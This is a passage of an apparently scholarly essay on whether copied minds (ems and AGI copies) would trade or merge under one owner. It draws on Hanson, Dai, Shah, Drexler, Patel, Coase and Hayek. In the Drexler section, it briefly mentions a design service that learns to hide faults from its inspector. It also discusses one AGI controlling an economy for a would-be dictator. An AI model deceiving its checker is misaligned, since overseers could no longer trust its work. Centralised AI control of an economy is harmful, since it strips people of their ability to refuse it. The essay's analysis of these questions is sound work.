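Hanson usually assumes that merging is impossible. In his conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) limited his forecast to an early period in which nobody can merge copies that have diverged or take a mind apart and reuse the pieces. When an audience member suggested that everyone would eventually merge into one great individual, Hanson replied that something like that would probably happen, but not yet.

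If merging becomes cheap and keeps most of what each copy has learned, Hanson's objection about knowledge trapped in separate copies fails. His objection about innovation also becomes much weaker, because a lineage could absorb a copy's discoveries before deleting the copy. Specialists might still do better than the merged mind if skills compete for capacity, but they could be forks of one lineage.

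The argument about contracts still holds if merging is cheap. Cheap merging would make a superorganism more capable, but it would not make contracts more expensive to enforce or reduce what separate clans gain from them. If merging also worked between ems descended from different humans, one clan could sell a skill directly to another. The two would then trade knowledge instead of labour, at least until each had learned what it wanted from the other.

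Merging would also create a difficulty for Shulman if Hanson is right to doubt that a mind's values are easy to separate from the rest of it. Merging in a lawyer's year of experience would then also bring in any changes that year had made to her loyalties. Resetting her to a saved state would avoid this but lose the experience. A superorganism would have to decide how much risk to its unity to accept for the sake of learning, and would have to keep testing the merged mind. Hanson's worry about the disadvantages of shared values would therefore still apply, though less strongly.

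### The thousand clans of *The Age of Em*

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an em economy in which most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Each of these clans has a single name, such as John, that everybody recognizes. Their members are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and they discriminate against ems from less common clans.

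Hanson also uses the figure of a thousand in his wage forecast. He expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, describes the entire em society as stemming from the original 1,000 uploaded brains. The book makes the narrower claim that the leading thousand clans receive most of the wages and smaller clans exist alongside them.

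In the 2012 talk, the estimate was perhaps 300 humans. These are rough guesses, and whether the number is 300 or 1,000 matters little to the question of trade. If 1,000 clans shared the whole market, the average share would be 0.1%, and with 300 it would be about 0.3%. Hanson expects actual shares to be very unequal.

In the blog post *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, and probably no clan to make up more than a third of all ems. He bases this on an analogy with firms that sell consumer products. He cites a study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, in which a few firms held most of the market in the large majority of product categories that gave a clear result, though the largest share was only 75%. Firms are much less concentrated across the whole economy, and Hanson infers that they do worse when they handle too many categories at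 once.

The comparison assumes that a clan entering too many occupations would face much the same problems as a firm selling too many products. Hanson says in the same post that a new management trick for handling diverse products might let firms worldwide merge into a few. Copying might be such a trick. In the 2012 talk he describes a firm of 341 people in which every manager has four subordinates, and proposes replacing the top 21 managers with one em running 21 times as fast, which would remove the need for many of the meetings between them. He expects this to permit larger organizations. If copying also made diverse organizations easier to run, the evidence from consumer brands would be a poor guide to the number of clans.

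Employers would have their own reasons to avoid relying on one clan. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that em firms and cities would be wary of clans whose members cooperate too strongly, because such clans could favour their own members for jobs that others would do better. He expects em societies to give up some cooperation for flexibility, much as industrial societies did when they weakened family clans. *The Age of Em* gives the example of expert advice, which becomes less reliable if experts protect fellow clan members. These concerns apply mainly where the employer and the clan have different interests. Hanson expects clans to buy into the firms where they work, and a clan that owned a firm outright would have less to fear from favouritism towards its own copies, though it could still suffer if people were put in the wrong jobs.

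Familiarity would help clans that are already large. Ems who meet the same few hundred types throughout their lives would know what to expect from each, and might prefer them to strangers. This could protect a successful clan against a slightly better newcomer, but it does little to explain why there would be several hundred types instead of ten.

A better reason is the need for different people on the same team. Hanson expects the members of a work team to be similar in features such as age but to differ in their sources of information and styles of thinking. Training copies of one person differently could produce some of these differences. But if a style of thinking depends on the original brain, a clan copied from one person might have to hire someone from outside to get it. Experiments would be needed to show whether mixed teams outperform teams of copies.

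Employers would often copy a whole team at once. If a hundred ems from different clans worked well together and there were demand for twenty such teams, the employer would copy all hundred members nineteen times, and everyone would keep their colleagues and friends. Hanson thinks such teams would usually not include two copies of the same person, because that would be a bit weird for them. In markets for mass labour, a team's members would start together, socialize mainly with one another, and end or retire together. In niche markets, where employers need only a few workers of a given kind, colleagues would coordinate less closely when they start and end.

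Copying a team also copies its division of labour, including the roles that different clans fill. The clans could agree on terms once and apply them to every copy of the team. Hanson expects clans to act as units in labour negotiations, so they could trade a large amount of labour with relatively little bargaining.

Hanson also describes cases in which a single lineage does a whole job. A software developer designs the main parts of a program, then splits into copies who each take one part and split again for the smaller parts. As the pieces are finished and tested, most of the copies end, until one remains who wrote the entire system. A plumber starts each day by making a thousand copies, each of which does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers an easy life, although he and his copies together have spent a very large fraction of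 their time working.

These short-lived copies, which the book calls *spurs*, do most of the work in the em economy. Hanson estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, but they give up the chance to learn from their tasks. He therefore accepts a version of Shulman's first step, including the loss of learning he had raised as an objection to resets. In his account, ems see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, which requires much less of them than being ready to die for the clan.

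A clan's prices would also depend on which other ems employers could hire. Hanson expects some ems to be open source, letting anyone copy and employ them for the cost of hardware. If an open-source lawyer produces $100 of work a day and a leading clan's lawyer produces $120 on the same machine, an employer will pay the clan at most $20 a day above the hardware rent. A clan could therefore keep its customers and still earn little from each copy.

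### Clans of biological clones

The pseudonymous writer Gwern considers a slower kind of copying in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes on humans reproducing by cloning. The clones share genes but must grow up and learn their trades individually. Gwern still expects particular clans to dominate particular occupations, with markets and the division of labour remaining in place. Over many lifetimes, clans would move towards the work that suited them, because a clan with a long record in a job is cheaper to recruit from and train.

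Much of a clan's advantage would come from what it learned about itself. After teaching thousands of nearly identical pupils, its teachers would know where the next one was likely to get confused. Because its members vary so little, a clan could run perhaps 10 to 100 times as many experiments of the same quality as an organization studying the same number of unrelated people. Gwern warns that the results might not apply to anyone else: "in Clone World, scientists can cure cancer in Mikes". A rival that stole a clan's discoveries couldn't be sure which of them would work on its own members. The clan itself would have little reason to find out, since the answer would mainly help its competitors.

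Shulman counted such private knowledge as an advantage for superorganisms, which it would be against unrelated individuals. But between two large clans, it could keep both in business. If a legal clan has spent a century learning how to train its own members, an engineering clan can't simply borrow the method. It has to buy legal work or run its own experiments, which may take another century if each generation of lawyers has to grow up first. Ems could repeat the experiments much faster, and a buyer or thief could skip them by obtaining a copy of a fully trained lawyer. Hanson expects ems to be obsessed with preventing such theft, partly because a stolen copy could compete with the clan that paid for its training.

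## One owner or many: the cost of coordinating copies

A clan that hires out a trained lawyer faces *transaction costs*, because it has to negotiate a contract and then watch for illegal copies of her. If it keeps her for its own work, somebody has to decide what she should do and tell her what the rest of the clan is doing, which creates *internal coordination costs*. Economists explain the size of firms by the balance between these costs, and that balance also affects how many owners would share the work of copied minds.

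### Where a firm stops growing

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone gives orders in an economy that prices are supposed to coordinate. A workman who moves from one department to another usually does so because his employer told him to, not because the other department offered him more. Coase rejected the idea that firms exist because specialists need someone to fit their work together, since prices can do that too.

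Coase answered that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. In a later article, which San José State University quotes in its notes on his work, he added the costs of finding someone to deal with and inspecting what they do. A long-term contract saves some of these costs, but the buyer often can't foresee what they will want in a year. An employment contract avoids this problem by limiting what the employer may ask for and leaving the details until later.

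Coase suggested that one big firm doesn't produce everything because each additional task costs more to direct as a firm grows, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and machines. Large firms may also have to pay more for managers who would rather run a small business of their own. A firm therefore grows until directing one more task costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm. He expected directing to cost more when tasks are farther apart or less alike.

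Suppose the firm with the thousand engineers can do any kind of work as cheaply as an outsider can. Using an outsider adds 10 cents per task in transaction costs. Directing the first kind of work in-house adds 1 cent per task, the second adds 2 cents, and so on. The firm will take on ten kinds of work and buy the eleventh. If an invention halves its internal costs, it will take on twenty. If the invention also halves transaction costs, the firm will go back to ten. Coase wrote in a footnote that most inventions change both costs, and that even the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of organizing work in-house.

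Copying is an invention of this kind. An owner who has tested one engineer copy knows a good deal about the other 999, so the owner doesn't have to interview each one. But a customer who has tried one copy of an outside lawyer also knows a good deal about the other copies. The customer could also let that copy read confidential papers and then delete it, much as rival superorganisms would reset Shulman's treaty inspectors. We can use Coase's theory to identify the two costs to compare, but not to determine which of them copying would reduce more.

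Both costs belong in the rule for retraining a fork. If m is the internal coordination cost per task and t is the transaction cost per task, retraining pays when

F/Q + c + m < p + t.

In the earlier example, the fork costs $1.05 per task and the outsider costs $1.01. The outsider can therefore keep the work unless dealing with the outsider costs at least 4 cents more per task than directing a fork.

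### Copies with the same aims

Wei Dai thinks copying would reduce the cost of coordination within firms so much that they would have little reason to stop growing. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he observes that many industries already favour large producers, because of fixed costs and networks that become more useful as they grow. Companies still stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people.

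Dai attributes much of the cost of coordination to differences in what people want. Employers have to monitor workers and audit accounts, and workers put effort into looking valuable. He imagines a company staffed entirely by copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly any job a person can. He argues that if every copy is trying to do what the chief executive wants, nearly all the costs of conflicting aims disappear.

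Conflicting aims also prevent useful sales. Suppose a monopolist can make a part for $10. One customer would pay up to $20 for it and another up to $13, but neither will reveal their limit. The monopolist earns $10 by charging $20 and selling one part, or $6 by charging $13 and selling two. So it charges $20, and the second customer goes without a part that was worth more to them than it cost to make. If the monopolist and its customers were divisions of one firm, run by copies with the same aims, they could tell one another what the part was worth to them and exchange parts at $10.

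In the example with ten kinds of work, Dai's argument implies that the firm's internal costs stay close to zero however many kinds it takes on. They never reach 10 cents, so the firm never saves money by buying from an outsider. Dai says that if output is all that matters, he can't see why it wouldn't be best for copies of one AGI to control everything.

Unlike the members of Shulman's superorganism, these copies don't have to accept deletion, as long as they reliably serve the same person. They also don't have to come from the same lineage, because two unrelated minds that both served the chief executive would have no conflict of interest either. The argument therefore supports having one owner more strongly than it supports having one lineage, although an owner might find it easier to test one mind for loyalty than several.

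### Divisions under one owner

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies with the same aims can still know different things and be good at different things. When he worked in large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan, to the extent that there was one, was too large and complex to understand easily, not that his aims conflicted with the company's. Explaining such a plan to thousands of loyal copies could still take a great deal of effort.

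Dai answered that nobody would have to explain the whole plan. He borrowed a model from Hanson in which each division works like a separate company, while a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. The divisions would not need to know more about each other than separate companies do. The chief executive could still have them charge each other efficient prices, so the combined firm would gain something and, in Dai's view, lose nothing.

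Shah thought a single company would lose a useful test. When separate companies do similar work, the failures show which methods to avoid, but divisions of one company succeed or fail together. He guessed that this effect was small. Dai said that the owner could keep separate accounts for each division and close any that lost money, unless its benefits to the others outweighed the losses, though he admitted that those benefits might be hard to judge. Shah had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly in its own field, leaving the owner with nothing to replace a bad one, but he wasn't sure this would happen.

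Dai's efficient prices would make the accounts less useful than he suggests. A legal division might spend $50 million on training and then $1 per task on computing. If it charges the other divisions $1 per task, its accounts will show a $50 million loss whether those divisions value each task at $1.01 or $100. The owner could ask them what the work was worth, and loyal copies would answer honestly but could still be wrong. The owner could also train a second legal division for another $50 million and compare the two, which would bring back some competition.

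By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt firms significantly more than their other problems do. Dai had pointed him to Hanson's list of ways firms are inefficient, and most of them seemed to come from differences in values. Dai remained somewhat uncertain because he had never found out why Hanson thought minds with identical values could still coordinate badly. Both were reasoning from firms staffed by humans, who always have some conflicts of interest, so it is hard to know how serious the other problems would be without those conflicts.

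Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, describes one such coordination problem in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). Suppose a developer trains a team of AIs by rewarding every member for the team's results. When one member begins to learn a new skill, it may disrupt the others' work. The reward then falls, and the learner is trained to give up the skill. This can happen even though all the members have the same goal, because the reward falls whether the new skill is a bad idea or a good one that needs practice. Ngo thinks this could be a particular problem for a team made by copying a mind that learned alone.

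### Drexler's separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including services that develop new services, rather than a single mind that does everything. One service might design a bridge while another checks the design. Agents with goals of their own would be one type of product among many. He argues that all-purpose agents offer no compelling advantage over such a system, which also allows services to compete and to check each other.

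Shah pointed out that Dai's argument doesn't apply so well here, because services built for different tasks would probably have conflicts of interest. For instance, a service trained to produce designs that pass inspection might learn to hide faults from the inspector. Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect competition to push developers from separate services towards AGI. He also argued that an AGI working on its own improvement would progress faster than a collection of services with the same resources, since it would have no conflicts of interest to manage. Shah accepted this as an answer to one of Drexler's claims, but he thought the main argument for services was that they are easier to build, which Dai's point doesn't affect.

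The technical design doesn't require the services to have different owners. One company could develop all of them and use them only for its own work, however specialized each one is. Drexler also expects developers to pool what many instances learn and train on it centrally, as they can with self-driving cars, because this spreads the cost of learning over all users. An owner with more instances has more experience to pool, so Drexler's model could lead to highly specialized AI with only a few owners.

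### Who would hand over an economy?

Dai's argument about efficiency does not explain how one owner would come to control everything. He suggested that some countries might nationalize their productive resources and each place them under one AGI serving the country's leader or a small group. If Dai is right about the gains, these countries would outcompete any that did not do the same.

Shah expected antitrust law to stop companies from doing the same thing, since it already prevents monopolies from merging when they want to. Dai understood the law to forbid mergers that reduce competition, but two monopolies in different industries don't compete with each other. Shah thought courts would follow the spirit of the law, but said he would want to ask a lawyer.

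He also questioned whether countries compete in the way Dai's scenario requires. Unlike an inefficient company, which goes bankrupt, an inefficient country usually survives, and its voters may choose another government. Dai replied that such a country would fall behind in resources and bargaining power, and that military competition would add to the pressure. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He acknowledged that this example was also a reason for caution about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing.

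Ngo doubted that coordination costs would matter so much. In the comments on *AGIs as collectives*, he told Dai that he expected AGIs to differ greatly in intelligence, and that these differences would matter more. A lineage that produces 30% more per unit of compute than a perfectly coordinated rival could lose a fifth of its output to internal conflicts and still produce 4% more. This weakens Dai's argument, but it doesn't favour many owners, because the most intelligent lineage might have only one owner.

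His political objections seem more serious. People would want to know that an AGI was loyal before giving it all their resources, and it would be hard to convince them. If every copy served the same person, handing over the economy would also make that person a dictator. In a democracy, voters might reasonably reject that arrangement even if it greatly increased output.

### Patel's automated firm

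In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies review code, answer customers and conduct negotiations. A central AI, which he calls mega-Sundar, reabsorbs what they learn. It might do this through written summaries, by receiving their internal representations directly, or through precise changes to its weights.

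Like Hanson's em employers, the firm would copy whole teams, perhaps to take on a thousand projects at once. The copies would have different skills, because complex skills take up a lot of a model's capacity, but they would share most of their factual knowledge, which takes up little. The firm would direct its computing to the decisions that matter most, and Patel thinks spending $100 billion a year on mega-Sundar alone might be worthwhile.

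His question about paying another firm's markup leads him to ask why other firms would exist at all. Like Dai, he thinks lower internal costs will lead to much larger firms, since an exact copy is about as easy to communicate with as anyone could be. But he says much less about how copying would affect the costs of dealing with other firms. Two automated firms could also exchange precise information at high speed, if they trusted each other enough.

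Patel expects intellectual property to protect firms once talent no longer does. In his example, General Motors can get engineers as good as Tesla's by copying, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving used to train it.

Copying would also worsen one conflict of interest in the automated firm, between Mega-Sundar and the shareholders. Mega-Sundar would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know about as little as they do now. Dai avoids this problem by assuming that the copies serve the person in charge. Without that assumption, shareholders might prefer to own parts of several competing firms so that they could compare the firms' results.

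### A test from outside

Patel's reason for doubting that one giant firm is inevitable comes from Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes firms as learning on two levels. Inside the firm, managers make plans quickly and judge them by measures such as the number of daily users. The market gives much slower feedback, which in the worst case is bankruptcy. Managers can't easily fool themselves about bankruptcy, but they also can't learn much from it, because it is a single result of perhaps billions of decisions.

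Gwern illustrates the two levels with an experiment in which the AI company DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game *Quake*. During each match, the agents learned from points for actions such as capturing flags. Points arrived often enough for the agents to learn quickly, but an agent could score well while its team lost. After each set of matches, DeepMind therefore replaced the worst agents with altered versions of better ones, judging them only by wins. Some alterations changed how much an agent valued each kind of point, so selecting for wins gradually corrected what the agents were trying to do.

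DeepMind owned all 30 agents, so an outside test can evidently work with one owner, as long as there are several candidates and a result they can't redefine. The rules of the game determined which agents won, whereas a firm's customers decide whether its products succeed. Coase noted that the costs of retailing would disappear only if someone abolished consumers' choice, so even one big firm would normally have to persuade people to buy its products. But if customers have no other seller, a profit may show only that they needed the product. The owner could let its divisions compete for those customers, but nobody outside could replace the owner if its overall plan was bad.

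Gwern's concern about central planning is whether the planner is aiming at the right thing. An older objection was that planning takes too much computing power, but he observes that retailers and technology companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables, and he expects such planning to keep growing. Friedrich Hayek made a third objection, that planners lack local knowledge. Patel, who has 25% confidence in the whole picture, accepts that a firm can drift away from market demand as it grows, but thinks AI may shift the balance towards larger firms.

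Gwern also asks why the best companies haven't already taken over every industry. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and some fail, but they can't replicate because they are made of people. A new division may turn out nothing like its parent. Patel infers that automated firms will spread much more easily, since a successful one could copy its managers and their working habits into another industry. But copying a firm doesn't determine who owns the copy. An investor could put a hundred copies of a good firm into a hundred industries, give each a separate budget, and sell some of the firms to other people. One lineage would then run all hundred firms, which could still trade with each other.

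### When both costs fall

In his July 2026 essay, Beren Millidge is more cautious than Patel about what cheap communication does to firms, because cheap communication also makes outsiders easier to deal with. Suppose coordinating with the outside law practice costs 10 cents per task and directing a fork costs 3 cents. Adding the earlier production costs brings the total to $1.08 for the fork and $1.11 for the practice, so the firm uses the fork. If both coordination costs halve, the fork costs $1.065 and the practice $1.06, so the firm goes back to the practice.

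Millidge thinks the payment itself is a very small part of the cost of using a contractor. The buyer also has to explain the job, protect its secrets and check the results. If plans change, an employer can reassign an employee, while a contractor may want to renegotiate. Scientific research is especially hard to contract out because nobody can specify a discovery in advance or easily judge whether the work is going well. Companies therefore buy mostly standard products and keep open-ended work for their own employees.

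He mentions lawyers as an exception. He guesses that companies hire them from outside because they need them only occasionally, the stakes are high when they do, and licensing restricts who can practise. Copying would weaken the first reason, since a firm could store a copy of a trained lawyer and run it only when a dispute arose.

Millidge also expects minds to trade in smaller units than a whole mind's labour. People can share thoughts only through language, which he compares to a country with one port that only one ship may leave each day. AIs might pass skills or memories to one another directly and absorb parts of other minds. The engineer copy with a landlord problem could then borrow the ability to read a lease instead of hiring one of the lawyers. If borrowing were easy enough, few minds would need to keep every ability they used. Specialization would increase, but the specialists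 might be parts of minds that no one would call people.

Such a part has to fit the mind that receives it. Millidge points out that stored knowledge becomes harder to use as formats change, much as many websites from the 1990s no longer work properly. Minds also change how they represent things as they learn, so someone would have to keep updating the old parts. Forks of the same model would probably start with fewer differences, so they could exchange parts more easily than unrelated minds could. Forks with different owners might still charge each other for the parts.

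Millidge thinks that in the long run it may not matter whether one firm absorbs the economy or many firms become closely connected. If firms can deal with one another at almost no cost, they may coordinate so well that it makes sense to describe them as one large agent. This could be true of what they produce, but ownership would still decide who received the income and who could refuse a deal.

Millidge's essay begins by assuming that no single agent, or small group of them, has taken over the whole civilization, so it doesn't settle the disagreement with Dai. He also considers what might keep minds separate. They might value their independence, though he doubts that this would survive long competition with minds that didn't. A common type of mind might also have weaknesses that rarer types could exploit, which would prevent any type from taking over completely. But Millidge increasingly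 suspects that minds with enough computing power would have few such weaknesses.

That leaves the speed of light as a limit on the size of a mind. Millidge calculates that a mind might extend one to ten times the distance from the Earth to the Sun if its parts could wait minutes to hours for one another's messages. Every office and factory on Earth would fit inside a mind that size, but its parts would still have to work out which information was worth sending.

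## Local knowledge: can one mind hold what its copies learn?

The best-known argument against central planning is also about which information is worth sending. The facts needed to plan an economy are scattered among everyone in it, and many are useful only for a short time. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) complained that economists who treat planning as a mathematical problem assume that somebody already has all these facts.

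### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more concerned with what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper can earn a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies. Hayek thought using such facts was just as valuable to society as knowing a better technique.

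A planner who collected these facts as statistics would lose much of their value, because compiling a statistic means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Suppose a storekeeper reports to head office that the warehouse has 400 bags of cement. The storekeeper knows that thirty of them are damp and that a builder across the road would take those today at half price, but head office receives only the total.

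Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision. But that person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin goes up. People who use tin then use less of it, and makers of substitutes get more orders, although hardly any of them know what happened.

He thought that even a single mind would need such numbers. If it had all the data for a small economy, it would still give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the plan, and adjust a few of these numbers at a time rather than rework the entire plan after every change. One owner running every firm would therefore need something like the internal prices that Dai suggested for divisions, but the divisions would not need separate owners.

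### What copying changes

Knowledge can stay in one place because it is hard to put into words, because there is too much of it to send or store, or because its holder prefers to keep it secret. Copying helps most in the first case. In a 1952 passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Hayek wrote that a merchant's special knowledge cannot be formulated in general propositions or acquired once and for all. If a fork has managed a warehouse for a year, its owner can copy it, and the copy will know everything the fork knew, including things that neither could explain.

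But the copy immediately starts to go out of date. If the owner makes it on Monday, it won't know about Tuesday's delivery. Copying also gives the owner a second warehouse manager without teaching the owner's other minds what the manager knows. An owner with a thousand warehouses could bring copies of all the managers to head office, but each copy would still know about only one warehouse.

To know about all of them, one mind would have to read the managers' reports. The reports are easy to send, but there is a limit to how much a mind can consider at once. For AI models this limit is the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account while it works. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, put the largest windows of the time at a couple of thousand pages. If each manager wrote two pages a day, one day's reports would fill a window of that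 size.

Head office could ask for shorter reports, but then it might not hear about the damp cement. It could also divide the reports among many copies, but something would still have to combine their conclusions. Copying does give head office one advantage over Hayek's planner, who had only statistics. It can keep a recent copy of each manager and ask it follow-up questions, so nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter.

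A human manager might hide spare stock from head office to avoid running short, but a copy that shared the owner's aims would have no reason to. This was Dai's argument about conflicts of interest. Copying does much less about secrecy between competitors. A shipper who knows about a half-empty steamer profits only as long as competitors don't know. Copying gives the shipper more to protect, since a competitor who obtained a copy of the shipper's mind would also learn about every other steamer the shipper knew about.

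### The universal learner

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* treats nearly all of these obstacles as human limitations. Humans can't share their internal states, they learn slowly, and they lose something whenever they pass knowledge on. They have to negotiate to coordinate, and they can't use one brain for law and medicine at the same time. The essay suggests that none of this may apply to AI. A model that had mastered contract law could pass on the relevant weights, giving another model years of experience in milliseconds.

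The author supports this with idealized mathematical models of learning, in which one learner can do almost as well at any task as the best of several others. Those models assume unlimited computing. The author's practical evidence is that the leading general models are best at nearly everything AI does well, with minor exceptions such as the game of Go. Developers announce specialized medical or legal systems that beat the general models, but the next general model usually catches up within months. The author sees this as an example of the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise.

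Even if one model leads everywhere, this is mainly evidence about knowledge that developers can collect. The author attributes the models' success to learning from the whole internet. The internet contains a great deal of medicine and law, but probably not the condition of thirty bags of cement. A general model could therefore hold most of what Hayek was willing to leave to experts and still lack the knowledge he was worried about.

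The author also expects prices to become unnecessary once one intelligence can observe all its parts and share resources among them. Such an intelligence would not need to pay its parts, but a processor running a lawyer can't run a doctor at the same time. The intelligence would still have to compare the value of the two uses, and Hayek's numbers are a way of doing that. One commenter doubted the essay's title, writing that the brain is a large network whose parts pursue different objectives and that it would be shocking if they did nothing like trading.

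### Krier's case for many agents

The essay is a reply to a short post by Krier (2025), which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in December 2025. Krier called his thoughts half-baked. He agreed that smarter agents are better but also expected large improvements from organizing models better. Once many agents work together, somebody has to decide what they may do to one another, which behaviour to punish and how to settle conflicts.

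Krier expected most of the value of AI to come from products, which adapt a model's abilities to the needs of a particular group of users. The essay's author replied that making good products is itself a skill that a general model could learn, as people do. This seems right about design skill, but the model would still have to find out what the users want, and that may change, or they may have told only their current supplier.

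Their disagreement about innovation is harder to settle. Krier credits cooperation and competition, while the author says that people collaborate only because nobody can fit all knowledge into one head or live long enough to master it. Both explanations fit the history of human invention, because no inventors could merge their minds. Krier's points about running costs and context windows don't depend on that history, and the essay does much less to answer them. These points are reasons to use several instances or models, but one company could own them all and write the rules for their cooperation.

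### How much does a job require?

In the comments on *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, readers said that giving a model job-specific material amounts to specializing it. The author replied that any worker has to be told which job to do, and that the important question was whether one machine could hold the experience needed for two jobs and switch between them. The author thought this was already starting to happen.

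One commenter was not convinced, arguing that the leading models may be best at nearly everything, but each task requires its own context, and a model doesn't have all the contexts at once. The commenter expected a model that could learn any single job quickly, but not one that knew how to do every job. The commenter guessed that the number of important new contexts would always grow at least as fast as a model's capacity to learn them. The author agreed that the number of possible contexts is enormous, but thought that far fewer arise in economic life.

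The author also argued that each job needs very little context. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and they spend part of that time learning general professional skills that an AI would already have. The rest goes mostly to learning who their clients and colleagues are and what those people want. If this was still too much to share, the author thought a summary would usually be enough, because few things are as hard to compress as a random password.

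Suppose the author is right that a typical job needs only 50 pages. A company with a million different jobs would have 50 million pages, 25,000 times what a 2,000-page window can hold. The company could easily store them all, and any instance could start any job after reading the right 50. The company would then have little need to hire an outsider whose only advantage was longer experience. But no instance would know more than a few dozen jobs at once, so the company would be closer to a shared archive than to the hivemind the author has in mind.

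The estimate of six months to three years also covers only the time it takes to learn a job initially, but the storekeeper has to learn about new deliveries every morning. A summary can also leave out what the next decision needs. Last week's summary may be good enough for ordering more cement but useless for deciding which bags to sell today.

Some of these difficulties might disappear if models could keep learning as they work, which researchers call *continual learning*. The commenter who worried that forks with changing weights would become incompatible also considered instances that each keep a career's worth of notes in a very large context window. One instance could send the relevant notes to another, but part of a skill could be lost if it depended on other things the first instance had learned or on how that instance used words. The commenter thought a form of memory between weights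 and text might have the same problem, though AIs would probably still share skills much better than humans do.

Others worried about the instance receiving the knowledge. One wrote that you can copy the contents of one context window into another, but eventually the second window is full. If instances put the knowledge into their weights instead, they might forget older skills as they learned new ones. This commenter presumed that continual learning would solve this, and hoped that models would eventually exchange weights or internal signals instead of text. Another commenter compared using another model's weights to using someone else's software library, which can save a lot of work but takes a lot of effort to integrate and might contain something harmful. Experiments on merging can measure how much of each skill survives, but a buyer would also want to know what else was in the weights.

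One commenter thought that the world of many agents, which the essay rejects, might return because instances don't share some information by default, such as a company's internal documents, a user's preferences and an instance's own chain of reasoning. An owner who controls all the documents can let every instance read them. But if a law practice made up of copies worked for two rival companies, it would have to keep each client's papers away from the copies working for the other, or the clients would leave. The copies would then know different things despite having the same owner and lineage.

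### Moving knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what would happen to Hayek's argument if AI could separate local knowledge from the person who holds it. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. In their model, a café is worthless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, and at first only its manager has that knowledge. The parties decide who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbours like to eat.

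Afterwards the parties divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*. Each receives the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. A manager who owns her café could earn something without headquarters, so she gets a larger reward for her effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which may make the same effort more productive.

Let α be the fraction of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could obtain without headquarters. Let λ be the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Central ownership is certain to be better if

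λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from the averaging, which gives what a manager can do alone three times the weight of what she can do with only headquarters. If she can obtain a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is certain to be better once coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It may be better below that level too, because headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés.

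If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is better however large λ is. When headquarters deals with one manager, it can't use the other café without the other manager's knowledge. Owning the cafés therefore doesn't increase headquarters' reward for investing, but it reduces the managers' reward for learning about their neighbourhoods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this to be Hayek's case.

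They expect AI to make much more of this knowledge transferable. It can digitize records, learn an expert's habits from traces of their work, and find patterns that no person would notice. Headquarters could then own the knowledge along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α would apply again.

Headquarters also has to be able to use what it receives. With N cafés, of which headquarters can process K, and with similar managers, the condition becomes

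λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés, with α still at one fifth, the threshold is about 1.2 if headquarters can process all of them, 2.4 if it can process half, and 12 if it can process only ten. Larger context windows and better search would lower the threshold by increasing K. More copies at headquarters would increase K only if they could combine what they learned well enough to coordinate the cafés.

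The model assumes that the managers can never work together without headquarters, which rules out one way to gain from coordination through trade. It also assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same factor however many cafés it covers. The most important assumption for copied minds is that managers need a reward to make an effort. Copies that shared their owner's aims might study the neighbourhood just as carefully without owning anything. Local ownership would then lose its advantage, and even a small gain from coordination would favour headquarters.

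Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that people may keep an advantage in rare cases with little data, and in decisions that depend on reading someone's face, but they expect these exceptions to shrink. They also describe companies that centralized decisions with much older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away free samples. At Walmart, central managers decided what each store would stock, but they negotiated with outside manufacturers and shared live sales data with suppliers. Better information left Walmart's store managers less independent and made it easier for the company to trade with other firms.

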